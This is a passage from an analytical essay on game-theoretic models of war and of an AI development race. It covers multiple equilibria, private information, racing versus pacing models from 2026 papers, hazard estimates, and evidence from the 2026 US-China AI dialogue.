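By the late 1990s, scholars were also arguing about whether models like these were worth the effort. Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, judged recent formal work on security by its logic, its originality and its success in tests. He thought mathematics had made arguments more precise but had produced few new ideas and even fewer careful tests.

Multiple equilibria were part of Walt's case. In 1992, Harrison Wagner published a model in which a strong state retaliates against a first challenge to deter a second. Barry O'Neill then found another equilibrium of the same model, in which no state retaliates the first time and the challenger always returns. In a model by Barry Nalebuff, observers may see intervention as a sign of strength or as a bluff by a weak state, and whether intervention is rational depends on the refinement the analyst applies. Walt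 concluded that even a perfectly consistent model can fail to show what will happen unless the analyst adds a judgment about which equilibrium the players prefer.

He was also unimpressed by scholars who used ideas, institutions or culture to select the equilibrium. In his view, these outside factors then explain the outcome, and the game mainly provides a framework for describing it. He cited Garrett and Weingast's account of the European market as an example.

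This criticism is largely right about prediction. But Walt slightly misstates the folk theorem by presenting it as a result about games with incomplete information, which it does not require. And even if outside factors such as ideas and institutions select the outcome, the game can still show that an outcome would last once states expected it, and how much patience and monitoring that would take, which a historian could not learn from those factors alone.

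*International Security*, the journal that published Walt's article, printed several replies later in 1999. Powell defended modelling as a continuing exchange between models and evidence, in which each model makes its assumptions clear enough for others to revise. Lisa Martin surveyed journals and found that formal work had only a small place in security studies. In *Return of the Luddites*, Niou and Ordeshook argued that the field could not accumulate knowledge without rigorous deduction. Frank Zagare insisted that a theory has to be consistent before anyone can test it, and so did Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and James Morrow in their reply.

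None of these arguments removes the extra equilibria, but Walt's own example suggests a better defense of formal models, which is that they make the indeterminacy easier to see. O'Neill could find the second equilibrium because Wagner had written down the players, their moves and their payoffs. If Wagner had argued in ordinary prose that retaliation builds a reputation, the opposite outcome would have been just as possible but harder for readers to notice.

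### Unpredictable wars with a single equilibrium

Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, describes a different obstacle to prediction, which can exist even when a game has only one equilibrium. He starts from Fearon's 1995 argument that war is puzzling because it is costly. If two states could foresee the result of a war, both would do better to agree on that result without fighting. Fearon's main explanation for why states still fight is that each has private information about its strength or its willingness to fight, and a reason to exaggerate both.

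In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, so war is worth $50 to each on average, before costs. War costs A $20. Only B knows its own cost, which is equally likely to be anything from zero to some maximum, say $40. A demands a share, and B either accepts the rest or fights. If A demands $60, B is left with $40, so it accepts if war would cost it more than $10 and fights if less.

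A does not know B's cost, so it makes the same demand whatever that cost is. B's cost therefore determines whether there is war, and an outside analyst who knows no more than A cannot predict the outcome. If analysts found a visible sign that B would fight, A could see it too and would lower its demand. Gartzke concludes that states account for what they know when they bargain, so only what they do not know can lead to war.

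He goes too far in claiming that war should break out about half the time among states in this position. In his argument, A demands the most that an average opponent would accept, which is $70 here. B would reject that demand half the time, and A would average $50. If A demanded $60 instead, it would face war only 25 per cent of the time and average $52.50. A demand that leads to war half the time is A's best choice only if war costs A nothing.

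This correction makes the theory more useful to a forecaster. If war cost A $10 instead of $20, A would demand $65, and the risk of war would rise from 25 to 37.5 per cent. Analysts can sometimes estimate such costs, so they may be able to tell more dangerous crises from less dangerous ones. They still could not confidently predict the outcome of any single crisis. They would need about 210 crises of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting even that difference at the usual level of statistical significance.

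This is also why Gartzke thinks researchers cannot test such theories with a few case studies. If a theory puts the chance of war at 25 per cent, a single crisis can neither confirm nor refute it, whether or not it ends in war. They need a large sample that includes crises that ended peacefully.

The two obstacles to prediction require different evidence. In Gartzke's game, a spy who learned B's cost could predict the outcome exactly. In a repeated game with many equilibria, the spy would also have to learn what each government expected the other to do.

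But private information may not cause most wars. Fearon's 1995 article also described commitment problems, in which states can see a good bargain but cannot trust each other to keep it. For example, a declining state may attack because its rival cannot promise not to exploit its future strength. Gartzke thinks such wars are rare, since both sides can foresee that they would be long and costly. Powell (2006) thinks they matter more. He finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars, in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. If he is right, some wars should be easier to anticipate, because outsiders can often see the balance of power shifting.

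### Estimating the equilibrium from past crises

Some researchers have tried to infer from data which equilibrium the states were playing. Casey Crisman-Cox and Michael Gibilisco do this in *Estimating Signaling Games in International Relations* for the standard crisis game, in which one state can make a threat, its target can concede or resist, and the first state can then carry out the threat or back down. A leader who backs down may face a political penalty at home, known as an audience cost. Each state has some private information about its payoffs, and the game can have several equilibria.

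Researchers usually estimate such a model by having a computer try many sets of payoffs, calculate what each predicts, and keep the set that best fits the record. This method fails when some sets of payoffs have more than one equilibrium, because the computer has to pick one, and a tiny change in the payoffs can change its prediction sharply. In Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's simulations, the usual methods often failed to recover the true payoffs, regardless of sample size.

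One of Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's solutions is to estimate the states' expectations from the data. The researcher first estimates how often states of a given kind threaten, resist and back down, and assumes that the states understood their situation well enough to expect roughly these frequencies. The researcher then looks for the payoffs that would make the observed choices good replies to those expectations. This avoids having to list all the equilibria or choose among them. When Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco applied their methods to economic sanctions, they found that leaders with low or high audience costs were more likely to threaten sanctions than leaders in between, a pattern that the usual approach had missed.

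The first step requires many observations of states playing the same equilibrium. Suppose one state threatens another in 5 per cent of months. Ten years of monthly records would contain about six threats, from which a researcher could conclude only that the true rate was probably between 1 and 9 per cent. Narrowing that range to between 4 and 6 per cent would take about 1,800 monthly observations, or ten years of records for fifteen similar pairs of states. Researchers can find records on this scale for trade disputes and sanctions, but not for attempts to restrain a new military technology.

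Even a good estimate describes only the equilibrium that states have been playing. To predict the effect of a new treaty or weapon, an analyst has to change the payoffs in the model, and the new game may again have several equilibria. The analyst can infer from the old data what the states used to expect of each other, but not whether they will keep those expectations after the change.

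## What do models of the AI race predict?

There have been no past AI races from which to estimate what states expect of each other, so models of the race assume the payoffs. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman began this line of work in 2016 with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which each developer chooses once how much safety to give up for speed. Competition leads the developers to take risks, and knowing more about their rivals' progress can lead them to take more. In that model, the harm from a disaster cannot exceed the value of winning. Two papers from 2026 weigh disaster against defeat in different ways and reach opposite forecasts.

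### Choosing the game chooses the forecast

In the prisoner's dilemma from *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, described earlier, each state's payoff depends only on its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Disaster does not affect the payoffs, and safety work slows the growth of capability. The paper concludes that competition "locks the world into a high-risk equilibrium".

With these payoffs, the states may not be in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose racing adds 1 to a state's capability. If both states pause, each gets 0, and if both race, each gets 1 − ψ. Mutual racing is worse for them than mutual pausing only if ψ is above 1, but the paper assumes only that ψ is above 0. If ψ is 0.5, both states gain from racing together and neither has a reason to want a treaty. The harm then falls on the world at large or on the future. The paper leaves this harm out on the grounds that strategic defeat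 is an immediate danger while misalignment is a later one. Governments may well think this way, but the model assumes that they do without showing it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a race that can end in a disaster worse than losing. Two states each choose once whether to pause or race towards superintelligence. A safe victory is worth 1, and the loser gets nothing if the winner takes everything. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a racer that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control, in which case both states lose *C*.

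Suppose the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything, and racing against a state that pauses raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 per cent. The formulas in the paper's appendix then give these results:

| Cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory | Equilibria |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Both race, or both pause |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause |

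The paper argues that self-interest could lead states to a moratorium. Self-interest is enough to produce one only in the bottom row. In the middle row, which covers a wide range of costs, the states are in a stag hunt. Roussel and colleagues say diplomatic trust and signals of intention determine the outcome there.

A lead can change the result. If *C* is 3 and one state is far enough ahead to win 88 per cent of the time when both make the same choice, the only equilibrium is for the leader to pause and the laggard to race. The leader's advantage lets it be careful, while the laggard has little chance of winning unless it races.

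The model also makes pausing look better than it probably is. In the model, one of the states always ends up with superintelligence, and if both pause, the winner gets it with no risk, so the "moratorium" amounts to slow, perfectly safe development. A government that expected a pause to last indefinitely, or to leave some risk at the end, would find pausing less attractive.

The AI-race experiment described earlier has the same structure if players can only choose Safe or Unsafe for the whole game. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that both choices are equilibria when the maximum risk of a setback is between about 52 and 92 per cent. The groups with maximum risks of 60 and 90 per cent were both in that range, which may help explain why they behaved alike.

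### A race against a moving safety threshold

A single choice leaves out how rivals respond to each other as the technology advances. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time:

1. Each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past development.
2. A safety threshold, which stands for the state of safety research and of institutions, rises at a fixed speed between 0 and 1.
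3. While the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold, there is no danger. Above it, disaster can strike at any moment and would end both firms' profits for good. The hazard is the rate at which it strikes, and it may grow as the leading firm gets further above the threshold.
4. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's.

Pacing means moving along the threshold as fast as safety work progresses. Since the danger may grow during a race, Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make an endless race as unattractive as the real one.

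In one of their examples, the return on a firm's own capability is α = 2, the effect of its rival's capability is β = 1, the discount rate is *r* = 3, and the safety threshold rises at speed *g* = 0.5. Two numbers then divide the possible hazards into regions:

- The lower cutoff is (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5. This is how much faster both firms' profits grow if they race together than if they pace together.
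- The upper cutoff is (1 − *g*)α = 1. This is how much growth a firm gives up by slowing from racing to pacing when its rival's behavior stays the same.

If the effective hazard is below 0.5, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not, because the extra growth is worth the danger. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. These are Markov perfect equilibria, in which behavior depends only on the two firms' capabilities and the safety threshold. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, that restriction left only racing. Pacing can survive here because a firm that sprints ahead changes the capabilities, and its rival responds by racing to catch up. The sprint may therefore bring only a temporary lead and a period of danger.

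At an effective hazard of 0.9, both patterns are possible. For each unit of a firm's initial profits, permanent pacing is worth

1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) = 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40,

and permanent racing is worth

1/(*r* − (α − β) + 0.9) = 1/2.9 ≈ 0.345.

Both firms would rather pace, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose the leader is at the safety threshold and 0.1 ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival races at 1, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time, so the value of slowing depends on what the rival does next.

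| What the leader does | What the rival does | Value to the leader |
|---|---|---|
| Races throughout | Races throughout | 0.3448 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then races | Races throughout | 0.3396 |
| Slows until the rival catches up, then paces | Catches up, then paces | 0.3699 |

The first two values are Fudenberg and Koh's, and the third follows from their formulas. Slowing down lowers the leader's payoff by 0.005 if the rival is a committed racer and raises it by 0.025 if the rival is willing to pace. If the leader's only options are to slow down or keep racing, it should slow down when it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to pace after catching up. The model does not show whether the actual probability is 10 per cent or 30 per cent.

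The effective hazard still matters inside the middle region. At a hazard of 0.8, the same leader would gain from slowing down only if it thought the rival at least 46 per cent likely to pace. At 0.7, it would not gain from slowing down even if it were certain that the rival would pace.

The example's unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, a discount rate of 3 means that one unit lasts 30 years. The cutoffs are then annual disaster risks of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent, and an effective hazard of 0.9 is about 3 per cent a year.

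The equilibrium that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing does not always produce pacing. Suppose the annual risk is 3 per cent whenever capabilities are above the safety threshold, however far above, and that two tied firms are already above it. They will stop and wait only if safety work can catch up within about 3.7 years. If it needs longer, both firms race. A forecaster therefore has to know both how dangerous it is for capabilities to outrun safety and how far they have already done so.

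### Do the regions survive when firms can make threats?

Firms that remember past conduct can also use punishments such as grim trigger, which usually adds equilibria. In this model, however, threats cannot sustain permanent pacing below the lower cutoff. A firm that races forever from a tie on the threshold is guaranteed at least the value of joint racing, whatever its rival does. If that exceeds the value of pacing, no threat can deter the firm from racing.

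The outcome in the middle region remains open. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if the hazard never rises above the upper cutoff, grim trigger can sustain permanent pacing exactly when both firms prefer it to racing. They also find cases where patient firms do even better by taking turns racing ahead, as states could in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

Fudenberg and Koh also show that, in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, two firms tied on the threshold both race forever if the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff and the firms discount the future heavily enough. In the example, this condition requires the discount rate and the hazard to add up to more than 5, which they do not with a discount rate of 3. Permanent pacing is still impossible in the example, but the theorem does not rule out temporary slowing.

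For more dangerous races, Fudenberg and Koh derive an upper limit on the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm that pauses alone is partly protected because its rival also wants to survive, so every equilibrium must give it at least a certain payoff. An equilibrium that is too dangerous would give the firms less than this minimum. The result requires safety to advance at more than half the speed of racing, and the example falls just short of that.

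This ceiling can be informative only above the upper cutoff. In the middle region, endless racing is an equilibrium, so any ceiling that holds for every equilibrium must be at least as high as the risk of an endless race.

### How much trust does stopping take?

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms developing a technology, whose only choice is when to stop for good. In the model, the danger comes from developing the technology rather than having it, so it ends when both firms have stopped.

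If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then in every equilibrium the technology advances at least as far as a firm would take it if its rival had never started. It advances no further than a firm would take it if that firm always believed, wrongly, that its rival was about to stop. In one example, better technology lowers the firms' costs and they compete by choosing how much to sell. The technology ends up between 0.51 and 0.59 in every equilibrium. In another, the firms compete for shares of a growing prize, and one set of parameter values gives a range from about 1.9 to 3.5. An analyst could make a useful forecast from either range without knowing which equilibrium the firms would play.

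These limits depend on trust as well as on good information. Suppose that each firm might be "crazy" and never stop, and that a firm notices only after a delay that its rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh find three zones of trust. For the values in their main example and an average delay of two units of time, their formulas put the boundaries here:

| How likely each firm thinks the other is to be rational | What can happen |
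|---|---|
| Below 9% | In every equilibrium, nobody stops and disaster is certain |
| 9% to 17% | Rational firms stop at once, or nobody ever stops |
| Above 17% | Rational firms can stop at once, and the chance that two of them never stop has an upper limit |

If each firm thinks the other 50 per cent likely to be rational, that upper limit is about 4 per cent.

The boundaries are low because racing in this example is very dangerous. The hazard is ten times the discount rate, so if firms discount at 10 per cent a year, they can expect disaster after about a year of racing. Stopping is therefore worthwhile even if there is only a small chance that the rival will stop too. If the hazard is 0.6 instead of 1, the middle zone disappears and every equilibrium ends in disaster unless each firm believes there is at least a 38 per cent chance that the other is rational.

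Learning sooner that a rival has stopped can remove the equilibrium in which firms stop together. Suppose each firm thinks there is about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If it takes an average of three years to learn that a rival has stopped, stopping together is one of the equilibria. If it takes one year, endless racing is the only equilibrium, because each firm would rather keep going until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, and a shorter delay means it loses less by waiting. If it takes six months, a firm can be willing to stop first because a rational rival will follow soon enough, so endless racing is no longer certain.

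*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* gives a more favorable view of transparency. In its model, a firm can build up capability in secret before deploying it, and firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before others detect this progress is short enough. With the 30-year unit above and a constant annual risk of 2 per cent, the longest delay that still allows pacing is 2.6 years. At 3 per cent, it is about 18 years. Shortening the delay never hurts in this model, and Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the firms could shorten it.

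*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which verification can calm the early stages but set off a sprint at the end, when a laggard sees that its rival is about to win everything. Its remedy is for the winner to share the prize. Katzke and Futerman point out that inspections can expose military secrets, so a state may prefer a costly arms race to a treaty. But they think states would accept that exposure for a treaty on superintelligence, because the benefits would be so large. Predicting whether inspections will help therefore requires knowing how much the rivals already trust each other, how close they are to the finish, and what the inspectors would see.

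### From firms to states

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's papers are about firms that maximise profits. Each suggests in a footnote that its model might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but neither develops that application.

A government might be more willing to pace than the firms in the model. In a disaster, those firms lose only their future profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the harm to society. A government that cares about its citizens' survival would count much more of that harm.

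States may also care more than firms about their relative position. In the first model, this means β is closer to α. If β rises from 1 to 1.9, the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.05 and the upper cutoff stays at 1. Pacing becomes possible at almost any level of danger, because the rivals gain almost nothing by advancing together. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* treats this kind of rivalry as the reason states must race. In this model, it mostly widens the region in which either outcome can occur.

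The most serious omission from these models is the possibility that a firm could use its lead to defeat the other for good. In the models, a lead brings higher profits while the contest goes on. If a state could use its lead to disarm its rival, the earlier reasoning about a victory that ends the contest would apply, and the cutoffs would no longer be reliable.

### What can a model with several equilibria predict?

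A model with several equilibria can still make testable predictions. Even if it does not explain how players choose an equilibrium, it can limit the patterns that should appear in data. Boyan Jovanovic set out the general argument in *Observable Implications of Models with Multiple Equilibria* (1989).

Suppose a researcher could observe a hundred pairs of firms in each of Fudenberg and Koh's three regions, all starting at the safety threshold. The model predicts that no pair in the low-hazard region will pace permanently, so it would be wrong if twenty did. In the middle region, any number from zero to a hundred would be consistent with the model.

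The same reasoning gives a forecaster a range of probabilities. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the hazard is in the low region, a 45 per cent chance for the middle region and a 25 per cent chance for the high region. If the firms will either race or pace, the model implies only that the chance they race is between 30 and 75 per cent.

The fact that two firms are racing is weak evidence that they could not cooperate. If they are racing in equilibrium, their effective hazard is probably not above the upper cutoff, but it could still be in the middle region, where both would be better off pacing and could sustain it.

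Models can also predict the direction of change. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, greater danger, faster safety progress and more patience can each make pacing possible or rule out racing, and never do the reverse. For example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, raising the speed of safety work from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers the cutoffs to 0.25 and 0.5, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If a change leaves the hazard on the same side of both cutoffs, the equilibria stay the same.

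The predictions about direction are only as reliable as the assumptions behind them. In *Racing to Ruin*, greater danger normally makes firms stop sooner. But Fudenberg and Koh find that this reverses if the danger continues after both have stopped. Firms then compare the profit from going further with the proportional increase in danger:

(increase in hazard)/(discount rate + hazard already present).

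Suppose one more step would raise profits by 8 per cent and the annual hazard by 2 percentage points, and that the discount rate is 10 per cent. The firms stop if the added hazard, divided by the sum of the discount rate and the existing hazard, exceeds the proportional gain in profits. If the existing hazard is 10 per cent, the ratio is 0.02/0.20, or 10 per cent, and the firms stop. If it is 40 per cent, the ratio is 0.02/0.50, or 4 per cent, and they continue because they have less expected future profit to lose. A forecaster who expects alarming evidence to slow a race therefore has to believe that stopping would remove most of the danger.

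The effect of patience varies too. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, patience favors pacing if the danger grows during the race, but doesn't change the cutoffs if the danger is constant. In the models of Fearon and of Caro-Burnett and colleagues discussed earlier, patience could delay agreement or make war more attractive.

### Can anyone measure the hazard?

Forecasting with the three regions requires estimating the hazard precisely enough to place it in one of them. In the example, the upper cutoff is only twice the lower one, so an estimate that could be off by a factor of three might fit all three regions.

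Expert surveys are the main source of risk estimates. Roussel and colleagues cite them to support their 15 per cent risk from racing. They report that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, and that the estimate for a bad or extremely bad outcome in an earlier survey was 31 per cent. These are total risks, but Fudenberg and Koh's model needs an annual hazard, so converting them requires assuming how many years the danger lasts. The table spreads each figure evenly over a period and compares the resulting annual hazard with the cutoffs of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent.

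| Total risk | Over 5 years | Over 10 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03% a year: racing only | 0.51% a year: racing only | 0.26% a year: racing only |
| 15% | 3.25% a year: both | 1.63% a year: racing only | 0.81% a year: racing only |
| 31% | 7.42% a year: pacing only | 3.71% a year: pacing only | 1.86% a year: both |

The figures also measure different things. Extinction is much narrower than a "bad" outcome. The model also requires an estimate of the danger that racing adds compared with pacing, which a survey about AI in general does not isolate. Roussel and colleagues warn that such surveys involve a lot of uncertainty.

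The cutoffs are also uncertain, because they depend on how much racing increases profits. If racing rather than pacing raised a firm's own annual profit growth by 30 percentage points, racing would remain an equilibrium at any constant annual risk of disaster below 30 per cent. The model exaggerates this effect by letting profits grow exponentially for as long as capability does. But in a young, fast-growing industry, even a high estimate of the risk might not rule out a race.

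Waiting for evidence would not help much. Ten years of racing without a disaster have about an 85 per cent chance of happening if the annual hazard is 1.7 per cent, and a 72 per cent chance if it is 3.3 per cent. Such a decade would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the lower rate by only about 1.2. An observer who considered the two rates equally likely at first would need about 180 years without a disaster to favor the lower one by 20 to 1. Smaller accidents and safety tests might provide evidence sooner, but someone would have to show how they relate to the chance of a catastrophe.

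A forecaster also needs to know what hazard decision-makers perceive, which may differ from the true one. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 and the founding of government safety institutes. This is reasonable evidence that concern grew in those years, but it does not show how bad governments think a disaster would be compared with losing the race. *C* measures that comparison, so we cannot use this evidence to place governments in a row of the first table.

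Fudenberg and Koh assume that both players know the hazard, but two governments may disagree about it. Suppose one believes the annual risk is 1 per cent and the other believes it is 4 per cent. The first government's estimate is below the lower cutoff, so it expects to do better by racing than by pacing forever. If the two are level when the first starts to race, the second cannot reduce the danger by falling behind, so it has reason to race too.

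## What evidence could show whether states will cooperate on AI?

The models of an AI race give a firm forecast when the danger is very low or very high, but allow both racing and pacing in between. Forecasting which of the two will occur requires evidence from outside the models. That evidence can bear on five unknowns that the models take as given.

| Unknown | What it determines in the model |
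|---|---|
| How each government ranks the possible outcomes | Which game the states are playing |
| What each expects the other to do | Whether restraint is worth the risk |
| How long each expects the contest to last | The discount factor |
| What each can observe of the other's conduct | How long cheating would pay before anyone responded |
| Which limits stand out to both | Which agreement they would try to keep |

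One event can bear on several factors that affect cooperation. If China admitted foreign inspectors to its data centres, for example, Washington would learn something about China's intentions and could also see more of its conduct.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November, and expected to meet again in Miami in December. In Washington they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. Each government published its own account. The White House's is *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which The Korea Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) also carries the Chinese State Council's wording.

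| | White House | State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The White House added that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Trump uses it for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording" but did not adopt the term. The two governments therefore probably mean the same technology. It is harder to tell what they mean by an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it is unclear which events would be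 serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

Neither government promised to slow AI development. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also". Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control". After the summit, Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reports that Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

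In a speech in New York on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that his plan contained no commitment to slow development.

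Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. Trump and Xi then met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes the Chinese account of the meeting, in which they promised greater cooperation on AI and an action plan for stable relations. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology.

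The Korea Times took the promised "next exchange" to mean the Shenzhen meeting. If that is right, the exchange produced a pledge of more cooperation. If the governments meant a separate session of officials, it is unclear whether that session took place on time or produced anything.

### How does each government see the payoffs?

To tell which game the states are playing, a forecaster needs to know how each government ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, only it races, or only its rival races. Budgets are useful evidence, since a government that fears losing control of AI should be willing to spend money and time to prevent that. Confidential assessments would be better, but outsiders usually have to wait decades to see them. Public statements are much easier to find, but they often cover only half of the ranking.

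Bessent told an audience in June that America's biggest risk on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026). This is good evidence that he would want the United States to race if China did. But racing is the best reply to racing in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. The two games differ in what a state prefers when its rival holds back, which Bessent's remark does not cover. A government study of how to respond to a verified Chinese pause would be much more informative.

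Trump's remarks in Shenzhen are more direct evidence of how he sees the danger. He called the technology "almost completely good", with "some bad elements" (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If he believes this, he probably thinks the harm from losing control is small compared with the value of winning. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, racing is the only equilibrium when that harm is small enough.

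Some influential people in China describe the danger differently. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, called in February for cooperation on catastrophic risks from AI. Before the May summit, the official newspaper *People's Daily* described AI safety risks as "increasingly apparent" and as a challenge both countries share. The same article warns that the experts it quotes do not speak for the government.

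Statements like these can mislead because they also serve other purposes. A state that is behind would gain from a pause that stopped its rival from pulling further ahead, so it has a reason to emphasise danger whether or not it is worried. A state that is ahead has a reason to play down the danger. A president who reassures investors may privately want an agreement, or may be trying to get better terms by appearing happy to race.

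Actions can mislead too, because governments are divided. The Straits Times reports that officials in Beijing attribute the November chip restrictions to splits within the Trump administration. If they are right, the restrictions show what some American officials want and are weaker evidence of how the president ranks the outcomes.

### When are the payoffs enough?

If evidence showed that one action was best for each government whatever its rival did, a forecaster could ignore most of the other unknowns. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, knowing what A expects of B doesn't help predict A's choice, because A does better by defecting either way. In the stag hunt used earlier, A holds back only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same, so an intelligence service that discovered how likely A thought this was could predict A's choice.

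Many people who predict an AI race believe that the governments' payoffs are of the first kind. If they are right, it is a mistake to search diplomatic statements for signs of trust, because no amount of trust would change either state's choice. This can be true even if only one government has such payoffs, as long as the other knows it. Similarly, if both governments thought that losing control was far worse than losing the race, each would hold back without having to trust the other.

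Using the prisoner's dilemma to predict that states will race requires evidence from outside the model that they face its payoffs. Even then, the prediction applies most clearly to a single choice, because repetition can make restraint worthwhile. To predict permanent racing, a forecaster also has to show that the contest will end soon, that cheating would go unnoticed for a long time, or that the first state to cheat could win for good.

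Someone who thinks the payoffs determine whether states will cooperate on AI can often ignore promises and focal points, but still has to consider how long the contest will last and what the states can observe.

### What does each expect the other to do?

If restraint is worthwhile only for a state that trusts its rival, the best evidence would be what each government privately predicts, as recorded in intelligence estimates, contingency plans and private messages between officials. Trump's claim that China also wanted to leave AI where it was is rare public evidence of a leader's expectation, and suggests that he did not expect China to slow down. But the claim also helped him justify his own policy, and he may have cared little whether it was accurate.

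Chinese expectations seem similar. Asia Times (2026) reports that before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators expected Washington to tighten its controls on China's AI development, and thought this would push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. Washington tightened them in November, so any Chinese official who had trusted this commentary would have had more reason to trust it.

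A state can try to change a rival's expectations by promising restraint. Game theorists call a message cheap talk if it does not bind the sender or directly change the sender's payoff. In *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann argued that such promises may carry no information even when both players would prefer to keep them.

The stag hunt illustrates his point after one change. Suppose that a state racing alone gets 3.5 instead of 3, because it also gains a small lead. Holding back together is still worth 4, racing together is worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. Both equilibria remain. Now consider what A would like B to do:

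- If A plans to hold back, it wants B to hold back too, because A then gets 4 instead of 0.
- If A plans to race, it still wants B to hold back, because A then gets 3.5 instead of 3.

A therefore has a reason to promise restraint whatever it plans to do, so B learns nothing from the promise. In the original stag hunt, a state that races gets 3 whatever its rival does, so it gains nothing by lying.

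*Cheap Talk* (Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin, 1996) distinguishes two tests of a promise. The first is whether the speaker would want to keep the promise if the listener believed it. A's promise passes, because if B holds back, A gets 4 by holding back and 3.5 by racing. The second is whether the speaker wants to be believed only when the promise is true, and A's promise fails it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint fails both tests.

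Farrell and Rabin took Aumann's argument seriously but suspected that talking would help people in a stag hunt anyway. Gary Charness tested this in an experiment published in 2000 and found that messages greatly increased cooperation, even with the kind of payoffs Aumann described. People may dislike lying, or take a promise as a sign that the speaker has noticed the better outcome. Governments may not behave the same way when a false promise could bring a military advantage.

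The same reasoning makes Trump's refusal to slow down more informative than a promise of restraint would have been. A government that planned to hold back would usually avoid making its rival expect a race, since that would make the rival more likely to race. The refusal could still be a bargaining position, or a message for American companies and voters.

### How much should talks and inspectors change a forecast?

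Bayes' rule gives a way to compare these kinds of evidence. Every number in this example is invented. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a government will show restraint. The analyst then learns that it has agreed to talks. A government that will show restraint would agree to talks with probability 0.9, but one that intends to race would also do so with probability 0.7, because talks are cheap and refusing them looks bad. The new probability of restraint is

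(0.3 × 0.9)/(0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27/0.76, or about 36 per cent.

Suppose instead that the government admits foreign inspectors to its largest data centres. This is costly, because the inspectors could discover a secret program or learn valuable techniques. A government that will show restraint does it with probability 0.3, and one that intends to race does it with probability 0.03. The new probability of restraint is

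(0.3 × 0.3)/(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.03) = 0.09/0.111, or about 81 per cent.

| What the analyst learns | Probability if the government will show restraint | Probability if it will race | Updated chance of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| It agrees to talks | 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
| It refuses talks | 0.1 | 0.3 | 13% |
| It admits inspectors | 0.3 | 0.03 | 81% |
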